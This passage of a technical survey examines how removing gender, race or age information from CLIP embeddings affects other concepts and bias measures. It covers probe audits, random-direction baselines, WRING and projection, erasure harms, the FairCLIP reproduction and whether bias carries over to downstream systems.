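The figures for plain projection need checking. The May 2023 version of the paper reports the same worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap (61.4, 86.4 and 25.0) for a different model and dataset, ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. One of the two entries is probably a copying error. The Waterbirds entry is more likely to be wrong, because the paper repeats the CelebA figures in an ablation, but the published version would be a better guide.

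Averaging over occupations can also hide an improvement. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* applied SFID, fitted on race labels, to ViT-B/32 and measured the largest gap between any two of three skin-tone bands on FACET. Averaged over occupations, this gap fell only from 13.5 to 13.3 points, and accuracy fell by half a point. In the occupation with the largest gap, the gap fell from 44.6 to 32.7 points. SFID reduced the gap in the worst occupation by only 2.3 points on XVLM and 1.3 on ResNet-50.

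## Finding out which other concepts have changed

Average recall can hide the loss of a concept that few captions mention. If only a handful of photographs in an archive show pregnant women, an edit that makes those photographs impossible to find will barely change Recall@5. Detecting such losses requires a separate test for each concept the edit was not meant to remove.

1. Before editing, write down the concepts to test. Include some that are closely tied to the attribute and some that have nothing to do with it.
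2. For each concept, train one probe on the original embeddings and another on the edited ones, and run the same text queries on both.
3. Repeat the tests after removing the same number of random directions.
4. Report every concept separately, and say whether its score rose or fell.

Researchers have carried out each of these steps, but no published study of CLIP embeddings seems to combine all four. The closest, *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), removes each of CelebA's 40 labels in turn from CLIP embeddings and trains probes for other labels as controls. It does this once with the labels least correlated with the removed one and once with the most correlated. The random-direction test comes from research on language models, and few studies of CLIP report whether an untargeted bias rose or fell.

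### Which concepts to list

Concepts that resemble the target are the most at risk. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports how erasing "cat" from the image generator Stable Diffusion, using several methods, affected its pictures of other things. With one method, Receler, the share of generated pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 100% to 27% for tigers and from 94% to 12% for lynxes. It stayed at 100% for houses and hot-air balloons, so an audit of only unrelated concepts would have found no damage. These methods change the generator itself, so losses from editing embeddings may be much smaller.

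The concepts tied to gender include makeup, jewellery, neckties, beards, hair length, pregnancy and religious dress such as headscarves. The list should also cover places and objects. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that a model could predict perceived gender from the background better than chance, even after the researchers covered the people in the pictures.

Existing labels cover part of this list. CelebA has labels for makeup, hair and earrings, and the 85 pairs that He and colleagues tested include all three. CelebA has no labels for pregnancy or religious dress, so testing those would require new labelled pictures. A few hundred would be enough for a rough check. With 200 pictures of people in headscarves and 200 of people without, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a large loss would be detectable.

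Some loss is unavoidable for concepts tied to the removed attribute. Most annotators infer a person's gender from a beard, so embeddings that fully hide gender can't also show clearly who has a beard. The owner of a collection should decide which losses are acceptable before removing the attribute. The owner of a photo archive might accept worse results for "a person with a beard" but not for "a pregnant woman".

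No list of concepts to check is complete, and Avitan and colleagues designed their edit with this in mind. It repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe for the target and moves each embedding to weaken the probe's prediction. Each move is restricted to directions in which the embedding's nearest unedited neighbours vary, and to a fraction of the distance to them. The idea is that if an embedding still looks natural, it probably keeps its other content. They report a better trade-off between hiding the target and preserving the control concepts than with comparable unconstrained edits, but their evidence covers only labelled concepts.

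### Probes for race, gender and age

Zhao and colleagues ran a small version of the probe test on FairFace, using embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/32. They removed race, gender or age, then trained new linear probes for all three. The table compares SFID, which overwrites 100 coordinates, with SPD, their own projection method.

| Attribute removed | Edit | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy |
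|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| Race | SFID | 70.9% | 94.5% | 60.2% |
| Race | SPD, 5 directions | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| Race | SPD, 10 directions | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| Gender | SFID | 71.3% | 94.0% | 59.9% |
| Gender | SPD, 5 directions | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Gender | SPD, 10 directions | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Age | SFID | 71.2% | 94.7% | 59.6% |
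| Age | SPD, 5 directions | 69.6% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Age | SPD, 10 directions | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |

Removing five directions worked well by this test. Accuracy on the target attribute fell sharply, and the largest loss on another attribute was 1.8 points, for race after age was removed. Removing ten age directions, however, lowered race accuracy from 71% to 31% and gender accuracy from 95% to 55%, while age accuracy stayed at 30%.

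Zhao and colleagues conclude that the later directions are more entangled with other attributes. For age, a simpler reason to stop at five is that removing five directions already reduces the probe's accuracy to what it would get by always predicting the most common age band. The paper puts chance at 11.1%, or one in nine age bands, but the bands aren't equally common. About 30% of the faces in FairFace are in the 20 to 29 band, so a probe that always predicted that band would be right about 30% of the time. Removing more directions to reach 11.1% would have damaged the embeddings without any benefit.

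Oddly, removing ten age directions reduced gender accuracy to 55.5%, while removing ten gender directions reduced it only to 59.3%. This may be because "ten directions" means ten rounds of INLP. Each round can remove one direction per group, so ten rounds could remove up to 90 directions for age, 70 for race and 20 for gender. Removing age also damaged other attributes the most, followed by race and then gender. But removing "one direction" for race left race accuracy at 71.5%, which would be surprising if that round had removed everything the first classifier used. Reporting the total number of dimensions removed would settle the question.

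SFID changed every probe's accuracy by less than 0.7 points, including the accuracy for gender, its target. Zhao and colleagues had argued that SFID inevitably disrupts other attributes because the coordinates important for different attributes overlap. The probe results don't support this, probably because the coordinates that SFID leaves alone contain much of the same information. But SFID also left gender intact, so leaving race and age intact doesn't show that it edits selectively, and results for untargeted concepts only make sense alongside the result for the target.

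These probes cover only three facial attributes, and no clothing, objects or activities. They are also retrained after each edit, so they can adapt to the changed embeddings, while a user's text query does not. A new probe can therefore still detect a concept easily when the usual query for it no longer works, so the audit needs to test both probes and text queries.

### Comparing with random directions

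Removing any direction from an embedding loses some information, so the random-direction test measures whether an edit harmed a concept more than a random edit of the same size would have.

For small edits, the expected effect of chance is easy to work out. Let δ be the difference between the average embeddings of pictures with and without glasses. If an edit removes k random directions from a space with d dimensions, the share of δ's squared length that it removes is, on average,

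$$\frac{k}{d}$$

Removing ten of 512 directions removes 2%, and removing 90 removes 18%. Neither looks large enough to explain why the gender probe's accuracy fell from 95% to 55% after age was removed, so the age directions must overlap heavily with those that encode gender. This is only an estimate, because a probe's accuracy also depends on how the embeddings vary along δ, and Zhao and colleagues did not run the test.

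*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the test for language models. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated it on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They removed grammatical information from BERT's vectors and measured how accurately the model still predicted words, then removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. Mean projection, one of their removal methods, removes the differences between the groups' average vectors.

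| Edit | Syntactic dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

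For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the damage from INLP can't count as evidence that BERT needs the grammatical information. The damage from mean projection and LEACE can count as evidence, because removing random directions had almost no effect in those comparisons.

The number of directions removed explains much of this difference. INLP needed 779 projections for dependencies and 765 for fine parts of speech, while mean projection and LEACE needed at most 45. Standard BERT vectors have only 768 coordinates, so removing as many random directions as INLP did leaves almost nothing, and any edit would look good by comparison.

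Demographic edits to CLIP usually remove few directions. Removing equally few at random will do almost no harm, so nearly any loss from the edit will look specific to the attribute. A stricter test, proposed here, would use random directions along which the embeddings vary as much as they do along the directions the edit removes. The nearest published comparisons on CLIP switched off random attention heads, as Yasser and colleagues did, or random features of a sparse autoencoder.

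Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct grammatical labels back to the edited vectors. If an edit has removed only grammar, this should restore accuracy. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy was about 97% for all three properties. After INLP it was only 87% for dependencies and 92% for fine parts of speech, so INLP must have removed other useful information. The test required changes to the way BERT makes its predictions, so these figures are better compared with one another than with the original 94.1%.

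The same test could help with concepts tied to gender in CLIP. If a probe for earrings does worse after the edit removes gender, the auditor could append each person's gender label to the edited embedding and retrain the probe. If the score recovers, the probe had only lost gender as a clue to whether someone is wearing earrings. If it doesn't, the edit has removed information about the earrings themselves.

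### Unrelated concepts in document embeddings

The best check on unrelated concepts comes from embeddings of documents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove a document's source or language, so that texts on the same subject would lie close together regardless of either. This greatly improved the searches it targeted. With one model, the share of Swiss court summaries whose German or Italian counterpart came first in the results rose from 17.5% to 82.6%.

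They then tested whether the edit had harmed anything else. They fitted two erasers to each of two embedding models, MiniLM and E5-base-v2. One eraser hid whether a text was a summary of a congressional bill or a newspaper article, and the other hid whether a summary of a court case came from LexisNexis or Wikipedia. They tested the edited embeddings on tasks from MTEB, a general collection of text benchmarks, covering legal search, news search and eight tests of sentence similarity. Average performance did not fall in any of the three areas. They also erased information about which language a text was in, tested how well the embeddings matched sentences with their translations, and again found no loss.

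A result of "no loss" is convincing only if the benchmarks can detect damage. These could, since performance on the same collection fell considerably when Fan and colleagues instead used principal component analysis to remove the embeddings' main axes of variation.

Erasure was unlikely to do much harm in these tests, though. With two sources, LEACE removes only one direction, and most benchmark tasks were unrelated to the sources. The closest match was legal search with the eraser fitted on court cases. One legal search task improved slightly, from 0.197 to 0.218 on a measure of ranking quality, and the others hardly changed. Gender in photographs is tied to many more things that people search for.

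Fan and colleagues also note that erasing language before retrieval had mixed results in an earlier study. They suggest that short queries may be less suited to erasure than whole documents, which matters for CLIP because its users mostly type short queries.

### Does projection amplify other biases?

Gerych and colleagues argue that projection can strengthen biases that nobody was trying to edit. They define the bias of a query v between two vectors, such as those for younger and older people, as the difference between its cosine similarities:

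$$b(v)=\cos(v,d_1)-\cos(v,d_2)$$

Let Π be the projection onto the gender subspace, so that removing gender leaves v − Πv. If d₁ and d₂ have length 1, writing out the two cosines for the edited query gives

$$b(v-\Pi v)=\frac{\|v\|}{\|v-\Pi v\|}\,b(v)+\frac{\Pi v\cdot d_2-\Pi v\cdot d_1}{\|v-\Pi v\|}$$

The factor in front of b(v) is greater than 1 whenever the edit removes anything, because projection shortens the query. The last term can be positive or negative, depending on how the removed component relates to age. It is zero if both age vectors are perpendicular to the gender subspace. In that case the age bias always grows, and Gerych and colleagues conclude that projection amplifies bias in all unrelated concepts.

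The algebra is right, but amplification by itself has no effect on search results if only the query is edited. Suppose the query has length 1 and its gender component has length 0.6. The rest has length 0.8, so the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the query's similarity was 0.30 with the vector for younger people and 0.20 with the one for older people, these become 0.375 and 0.25, and the bias grows from 0.10 to 0.125. But the score of every image in the collection is also divided by the same 0.8. An image x ranks according to

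$$(v-\Pi v)\cdot x$$

and the length of the edited query makes no difference to the order. Recall@K and MaxSkew therefore can't register the amplification. Only the subtraction of Πv · x can move one image past another.

The factor can change results in three other situations.

- If someone edits the images as well, each image has its own factor. Suppose two images have similarities of 0.20 and 0.22 with the edited query. If the gender component makes up 0.6 of the length of one and none of the other, editing the images raises 0.20 to 0.25 and leaves 0.22 alone, which reverses their order.
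- In zero-shot classification, an edit shortens each class prompt by a different amount. A prompt with a large gender component gains more from rescaling, and this can change which class an image gets.
- Probabilities and fixed thresholds also depend on the size of the similarities. With CLIP's scale factor of 100, increasing the difference between two labels from 0.02 to 0.025 raises the probability of the leading label from 88% to 92%, though it stays in the lead.

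WRING keeps the query's length, but this can't be what improves its rankings. They differ from projection's only because WRING adds back a neutral component, whose direction w is equally similar to all the group vectors. This adds to each image's score the term

$$\|\Pi v\|\,(w\cdot x)$$

When the two averages come from pictures of men and pictures of women, w mostly represents what the averages share, such as being a photograph of a face. WRING therefore restores some of the content that projecting out both averages deletes. Projecting out only the difference between the averages keeps that content, so comparing WRING with this simpler projection would show how much the rotation adds.

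### What the WRING experiments measured

Gerych and colleagues removed one concept from text queries and measured bias in another. On FairFace and CelebA, the concepts were gender and race, and the queries were words about appearance, behaviour and media portrayal, such as "elegant", "bossy" and "exotic". On the dog photographs, the concepts were breed and background. They looked at the top 1,000 results and repeated each experiment 100 times on resampled data.

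For a concept C, let $p_c$ be the share of group c among the top results and $d_c$ its share of the dataset. The bias is

$$D(C)=\max_{c\in C}|p_c-d_c|$$

and the main measure of side effects is the relative change

$$\frac{|D_{\text{after}}(C)-D_{\text{before}}(C)|}{D_{\text{before}}(C)}$$

The absolute value discards the direction of the change. The measure is 50% whether bias in race falls from 10 points to 5 or rises from 10 to 15. A high score therefore means that an edit is unpredictable, but not necessarily that it amplifies bias.

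In the detailed results for image directions, WRING changed the untargeted bias by less than projection did in 51 of 54 comparisons across three datasets, three CLIP models and three types of query. The largest differences between the methods came from removing race on CelebA. For behaviour queries with ViT-L/14, removing race changed gender bias by 20.5 points with projection and by 0.5 points with WRING.

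Gender bias must have risen for at least some of these queries, because it started at an average of 17.7 points and can't fall below zero, yet it changed by 20.5 points. The result is less certain, however, because CelebA's race labels came from CLIP itself.

An appendix gives the average change with its sign, as a percentage of the original bias. A plus means that the untargeted bias grew.

| Edit | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B |
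|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, text directions | −0.6% | −0.3% | +0.6% |
| Projection, image directions | +26.7% | +20.8% | +5.3% |
| SFID | +4.8% | +1.4% | −0.4% |
| WRING, text directions | −0.8% | +1.0% | +0.3% |
| WRING, image directions | +0.4% | −1.5% | +1.6% |

Projection with image directions increased other biases on average, but the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points. Projection with text directions changed almost nothing, including the target bias, which fell only from 0.167 to 0.150 on ViT-L/14 and rose on the other two models. Image directions reduced the target bias to between 0.040 and 0.048 with either projection or WRING. WRING with image directions is therefore the only edit in the table that removed most of the target bias and left the other bias about the same.

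This pattern fits the shared-content explanation better than the length explanation. Gerych and colleagues edited only the queries, so amplification can't have changed the results. Their text directions contain little shared content for projection to delete, while their image directions contain a lot.

The paper reports that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular on the two face datasets, with an average cosine of at most 0.026. That figure probably refers to text directions, because average pictures of faces should all be very similar.

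### Accuracy by age, skin tone and nose shape

Another experiment tested hair-colour classification on CelebA after gender was removed from the embeddings. Here each image is compared with several class prompts, so the amplification factor can affect which class is chosen. The table gives the accuracy gap between groups, in percentage points.

| Edit | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
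| None | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| WRING | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |

Every edit narrowed the gap for gender and widened the gaps for age, nose shape and skin tone. WRING did better than projection on age and much better on nose shape, but worse on skin tone, where its gap was 8.9 points and projection's was 6.4. These results are hard to reconcile with Gerych and colleagues' conclusion that WRING avoids hidden amplification. The table gives no error estimates, so the smaller differences may be noise.

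The gap can widen even when the worst-served group loses little accuracy. Under WRING, worst-group accuracy for skin tone fell by only 1.4 points, from 86.4% to 85.0%, while the gap grew by 3.6 points. If the gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, most of the increase came from higher accuracy for the best group. An audit should report each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

Gerych and colleagues also checked whether searches of a fashion catalogue still found the right type of garment. They conclude that WRING consistently maintains accuracy, but the results are more mixed. On the model trained on LAION-2B, using image directions to remove colour lowered accuracy for tops from 81.3% to 63.2%. On ViT-B/32, projecting out gender raised accuracy for tops from 43.8% to 85.9% but lowered it for trousers and other bottoms from 25.7% to 11.3%. Averaging the two garment types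 would show a clear improvement and hide the drop for bottoms.

### Reporting gains and losses separately

Researchers have reported results for each concept since at least 2018, when *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* plotted the F1 score of every object and action before and after removing gender from image representations. More recently, Yasser and colleagues replaced the output of four gender attention heads and measured accuracy on the 19 occupations with significant gender bias. Accuracy rose for 11, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 58.7%, but accuracy on soldiers rose by 5.7 points and accuracy on nurses fell by almost as much.

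Splitting the results by gender shows further changes. The edited model recognised 41.1% of female craft workers, up from 31.6%, but 38.6% of male ones, down from 41.5%.

Search precision can also improve for concepts tied to the removed attribute. In the supplement to *SEM*, Guimard and colleagues removed gender and measured the precision of searches for hair colour on CelebA. On the smaller CLIP model, precision rose from 62.9% to 65.9% with plain projection and to 72.8% with their autoencoder edit, but fell to 52.2% with another edit, ZSDebias. The gains probably occurred because gender is a misleading cue for hair colour.

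A rise or fall in a bias measure can only be judged against a reference share. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a reduction in age bias after its edit lowered the share of generated firefighters who looked young from 68.5% to 26.5%. Whether 26.5% is too low depends on how many firefighters ought to look young. The paper also found that removing gender bias from pictures of nurses changed the nurses' ethnicity and age.

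Averaging over several attributes can hide losses, just as averaging over occupations can. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained language models to show less gender bias and then tested them on other attributes. Overall scores improved, but bias worsened in ambiguous contexts, most consistently for physical appearance and also for sexual orientation and disability. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which also tested language models, religion had both the largest improvement and the largest deterioration when another attribute was the target. The same untargeted attribute can improve after one edit and worsen after another, so a result for one edit does not reliably predict the result for the next.

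Testing many concepts also produces false alarms. With 100 concepts and the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to have changed even if the edit affected none of them. Yasser and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to their tests on 42 occupations. This correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. An audit can apply it too, then retest the flagged concepts on new pictures.

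## Judging what the bias benchmarks leave out

Suppose a photo archive has 1,000 pictures of doctors, 300 of them women. The top 20 results for "a doctor" show 18 men, and the top 20 for "a female doctor" show 18 women. The archive's owner then removes all gender information from the text queries, and both searches return about 14 men and 6 women, so anyone searching for female doctors now gets mostly men. Even so, MaxSkew for "a doctor", measured against the gender mix of the collection, falls from ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 to zero, a perfect score.

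MaxSkew measures what happens to the neutral query, and the improvement there is real. How a better score affects people depends on which harm the score measures.

### Four harms and how to measure them

| Harm | Example | Measures that can detect it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed results | "A doctor" returns mostly men | MaxSkew, demographic parity gap | Wrong results, and damage to explicit queries |
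| Unequal error rates | The system recognises fewer female doctors than male ones | Equal-opportunity gap, worst-group accuracy, recall for each group | The gap misses a loss that affects every group equally |
| Demeaning labels | The system labels a person as an animal | Rate of harmful labels in each group | Insults that aren't on the list of labels |
| Erasure | "A female doctor" returns mostly men | Share of results that match an explicit query, for each group | Groups and topics that nobody thought to test |

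The wrong measure can make a serious harm look fair. If a model labels 10% of the people in every group as gorillas, its demographic parity gap is zero, although the label repeats a racist slur when the person is Black. For demeaning labels, how often a model applies them matters as well as the difference between groups.

Group rates also don't show whether the same people are affected repeatedly. Hazirbas and colleagues, who found large differences in harmful labels by skin tone, had almost five videos per participant on average. For 245 of 5,566 people (4.4%), the predictions were harmful in every video. Changing the lighting or pose probably wouldn't help these people much.

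### What counts as erasure

Erasure is harder to measure than the other three harms, because someone has to say what should have appeared. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, propose a definition for systems that process language. They define erasure as a de-emphasis of some target compared with a better alternative, and they ask testers to specify six things. For the photo archive, these could be:

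- the target, meaning who or what disappears (female doctors);
- the object of analysis, meaning where to look (the top 20 results for "a female doctor");
- the base knowledge that the output should reflect (the archive's 300 pictures of female doctors);
- the background conditions, meaning past patterns that the system shouldn't repeat (leaving women out of pictures of medicine);
- the alternative, meaning a better output (20 pictures of female doctors);
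- the de-emphasis, meaning how the actual output differs from the alternative (men take most of the top places).

The definition also applies to image search with little change. Liu and colleagues mention ranking, where an item can drop down a list or out of it. In one of their examples, Claude and ChatGPT were each asked to name three female deep learning researchers, and both included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. An image search that returns men for "a female doctor" fails in the same way.

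Specifying the base knowledge helps separate the effect of an edit from the effect of the collection, since an edit doesn't cause the absence of pictures that the archive never had.

The object of analysis has to be the search results, because a probe on the image vectors can't register an edit to the text queries. A simple test is to run an explicit query for each group g and compute

$$M_g=\frac{\text{number of top }k\text{ results that show group }g}{k}$$

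If $M_g$ is no higher than group g's share of the relevant pictures, naming the group no longer makes a difference. In the archive, $M_g$ for women falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which is their share of the doctors. Han and colleagues used this kind of measure to check explicit queries on FACET, but most studies of edited embeddings don't report one.

Erasure in descriptions is harder to test for. Liu and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research on image tagging, in which a picture of suffragists marching gets the tags "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are accurate but omit that the marchers are women protesting an injustice they suffered as women. Removing gender from image embeddings could plausibly make such tags more common. A demographic parity test would not detect the problem if pictures of marching men got the same tags.

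The definition doesn't produce a score, and two testers who choose different background conditions can reach different conclusions about the same output. Liu and colleagues found that researchers rarely say what a better output would look like. They criticise a study of "geographic erasure" for comparing a country's share of the world's English speakers with how often a language model names that country, because it is unclear why the two should match. The same objection applies to MaxSkew when researchers choose a reference share without defending it.

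### A method that met its own objective

Even a suitable measure can improve for the wrong reason. FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024 and which is unrelated to FairerCLIP, retrains CLIP so that matching images and texts are about equally similar in every group. Its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_{g}d(D,D_g)$$

Here D is the distribution of similarities between matching images and texts in a training batch, and $D_g$ is the same distribution for group g. The Sinkhorn distance, d, measures how much one distribution would have to shift to match the other. Luo and colleagues reported that the method improved both fairness and accuracy in detecting glaucoma from eye scans.

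Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* and found no consistent improvement. The penalty reduced the distance as designed. For Black patients, it fell from about 12,000 with ordinary retraining to 31 with the version of FairCLIP fitted to race. But the AUROC for glaucoma fell from 0.701 to 0.663, and the demographic parity gap for race widened from 8.8 to 11.8 points. The parity gaps for ethnicity and preferred language narrowed in the versions fitted to those attributes, but the gap for gender widened in the version fitted to gender. Results varied so much over the three runs that most of these differences could be noise.

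The results for language show how a fairness measure can mislead. FairCLIP narrowed the parity gap from 7.4 to 5.3 points, but the AUROC for Spanish-speaking patients fell from 0.628 to 0.509, which is close to guessing. A classifier that guesses at random flags every group at the same rate, so it has no parity gap. The figure for Spanish speakers is uncertain because only 2.7% of the patients in the dataset preferred a language other than English. That would be about 54 of the 2,000 test patients.

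Bakker and colleagues also found that the official code didn't match the published method and used the test data to choose the best version of the model. Their corrected version roughly matched ordinary retraining for gender and language but did worse for race and ethnicity. For gender recognition on FairFace, the AUROC was 0.981 with ordinary retraining and 0.982 with FairCLIP. These results give no good reason to prefer FairCLIP to ordinary retraining, though they don't prove that it can never help.

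### How the image collection changes the result

Bias scores also depend on the pictures being searched. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, built collections of 3,000 COCO photographs in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the people were men. They searched each collection with 250 captions of men and 250 of women, most of which probably named the person's gender, and measured how often the results showed the right gender. The table gives the difference in this rate between searches for men and for women, in percentage points, for the top five results. "Joint removal" is Zhang and colleagues' method, which edits texts and pictures together.

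| Model | 30% men | 50% men | 70% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.6 | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| CLIP with joint removal | 31.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| FairCLIP | 17.3 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 17.1 | 2.0 | 11.6 |

Searches for women matched more often when the collection had few men, and searches for men matched more often when it had few women. The same CLIP model therefore looks nearly fair or quite unfair depending on the collection. Joint removal widened the gap in two of the three collections and narrowed it in the third, so a test on any one of them would have been incomplete.

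The gap is a flawed measure of erasure because it also depends on the collection's gender balance. In the unbalanced collections, a search that ignored gender would match about 30% of requests for one gender and 70% for the other, a gap of 40 points. In the balanced collection, it would match half of the requests for each gender, so the gap would be zero. FairCLIP's gap of 0.9 points could therefore mean that it serves both genders well or that it often ignores the gender in the query. The match rates would show which, but the results table gives only the gaps. FairCLIP found fewer of the right pictures than unedited CLIP, with 45.1% in the top five compared with 52.9%.

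CLIP found the right picture in its top five for about 53% of captions in all three collections, so average accuracy didn't show how the collection affected the results. In the collection with 70% men, two reasonable measures of unequal treatment favoured different groups on the same searches. Searches for men were more likely to return the right gender, but searches for women were more likely to find the exact picture, by 11.3 points. Lazzaro and colleagues explain that a picture of a woman has fewer competitors when the collection contains few women.

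Lazzaro and colleagues showed that someone who can add pictures to a collection can deliberately make its results more skewed, even when the model has been trained to reduce bias. Owners who accept uploads should therefore repeat the bias tests as the collection grows, rather than rely on a score from when the model was installed.

### Whether bias in CLIP carries over to other systems

Many products use CLIP in a larger system that writes captions or answers questions about pictures. Reducing bias in CLIP helps the users of these products only if that bias carries over into the captions and answers, and two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether it does.

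*From Global to Local* compares ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. It connects each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trains only a small network between them, using the same data each time. It then compares each CLIP model's bias with that of the finished system. For CLIP, it measures MaxSkew and differences between groups in how often the model finds the right caption. For the finished systems, it measures differences in the quality of answers and captions, and how closely the wording follows a person's gender or skin tone.

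None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system. A CLIP model that did better on pictures of one group didn't reliably lead to a system that did better on that group.

With ten models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about three times in ten. The results rule out a very strong and consistent link, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

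The researchers' proposed explanation is that CLIP models become more alike once they are adapted to the same frozen language model. For each model, they listed the similarities between all pairs of test images, then computed the cosine between different models' lists. The average cosine rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 after. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because lists of positive numbers of similar size always have a high cosine. The lists (0.8, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.993, even though they rank the two image pairs in opposite order. Computing the correlation between the lists would have been a stricter test.

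Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, report a strong link, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 over 114 analyses of three models. In one of their experiments, they compared portraits with the 25 most pleasant words (A) and the 25 most unpleasant ones (B) from a list of 20,000 that people had rated. The bias of a portrait w is

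$$\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{standard deviation of }\cos(w,x)\text{ over }x\in A\cup B}$$

They then had the model retrieve the 500 words closest to each portrait and averaged the words' pleasantness ratings. Portraits that scored higher on the first measure also had higher average ratings.

A strong correlation is unsurprising here, because both measures come from the same cosine similarities. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues reply that the link isn't automatic, since its strength varies between groups and is weaker for underrepresented ones. But they calculated each correlation within a single group, for example over 1,000 portraits of Black women. Race and gender don't vary among these portraits, so something else must explain the differences in their scores. The experiment shows that pleasantness carries over from the embeddings to the results,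 but it doesn't quite show that bias against a group does.

The two studies are compatible. Zero-shot search uses CLIP's similarities directly, so changing the similarities changes the results. A captioning system passes the vectors through further layers, which learn from other data. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak links because they retrained the models for specific tasks.

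A third result, easily confused with these two, links bias in the embeddings to accuracy rather than to biased results. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues surveyed 131 CLIP models and found that this bias often correlated with performance on 35 standard tasks, at 0.3 to 0.8. The correlation was strongest for associations that harm nobody, such as musical instruments being more pleasant than weapons (0.78). More accurate models may learn all common associations better, including the harmful ones.

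Correlations between models are indirect evidence of whether an edit helps. A more direct test would be to train the same captioning system twice, once on edited embeddings and once on unedited ones, and compare the captions.

### The 2023 comparison across tasks

Ali and colleagues made a small attempt at this in 2023, within a broader comparison of mitigation methods across classification, retrieval and captioning. The models and methods are now old, but few later studies cover all three tasks.

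They compared CLIP-clip, the learned prompts of Berg and colleagues, and fair PCA, a projection that makes the embeddings uncorrelated with the attribute while keeping as much other information as possible. For retrieval, they added a simple alternative that does not change the embeddings. It replaces a search for "a photo of a doctor" with one for female doctors and one for male doctors, and takes half of the results from each.

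Fair PCA did best overall in classification. It reduced the differences between groups, and removing gender left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 63.8% on a mid-sized CLIP model. CLIP-clip also reduced the differences, but accuracy fell to 55.4% when it kept 400 of the 512 coordinates and to 40.3% when it kept 256. The learned prompts kept accuracy at 63.2% but reduced bias less.

The split queries did very well in retrieval, and Ali and colleagues suggest they may suit searches where the user wants variety. Someone choosing pictures of scientists for a recruitment brochure may want men and women equally represented, whatever the gender balance of the collection. A decision about individuals, however, calls for an outcome that doesn't depend on gender.

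So the ranking depended on the task. Splitting queries also relies on the gender information in the embeddings and would stop working if an edit removed it. An archive has to choose between the two approaches, at least for the same set of vectors.

Equal average similarity doesn't guarantee balanced results. After Fair PCA, the average similarity to pictures of men and women no longer differed significantly for most queries, but the top results could still favour one gender.

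Captioning was the weakest part of the comparison. Standard caption-quality scores showed no difference between men and women, but the wording of the captions differed. In one set of pictures of chefs, with gender inferred by CLIP itself, the word "chef" appeared in 36% of captions for men and 17% for women. Captions described a man repairing a car as "fixing a car" and a woman doing the same as "kneeling over a car". These omissions of women's work come close to erasure.

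When Ali and colleagues trained the captioning system on gender-neutral captions, it stopped misgendering people in their examples. Adding fair PCA or CLIP-clip seemed to produce more medical terms in captions of women who looked like doctors. They checked only a few hand-picked pictures, which is too little evidence to rank the methods.

### What the test materials leave out

Most bias scores in this field come from cropped faces and short prompts about character, such as "a photo of a smart person". These prompts have no right answer, so any strong preference for one group is suspicious, but nobody can tell whether the results are still good after debiasing. Ali and colleagues found that removing too many coordinates could make the results for "a funny person" essentially random. Random results from a balanced collection have almost no skew, so the bias score would improve even though the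 results had become worse.

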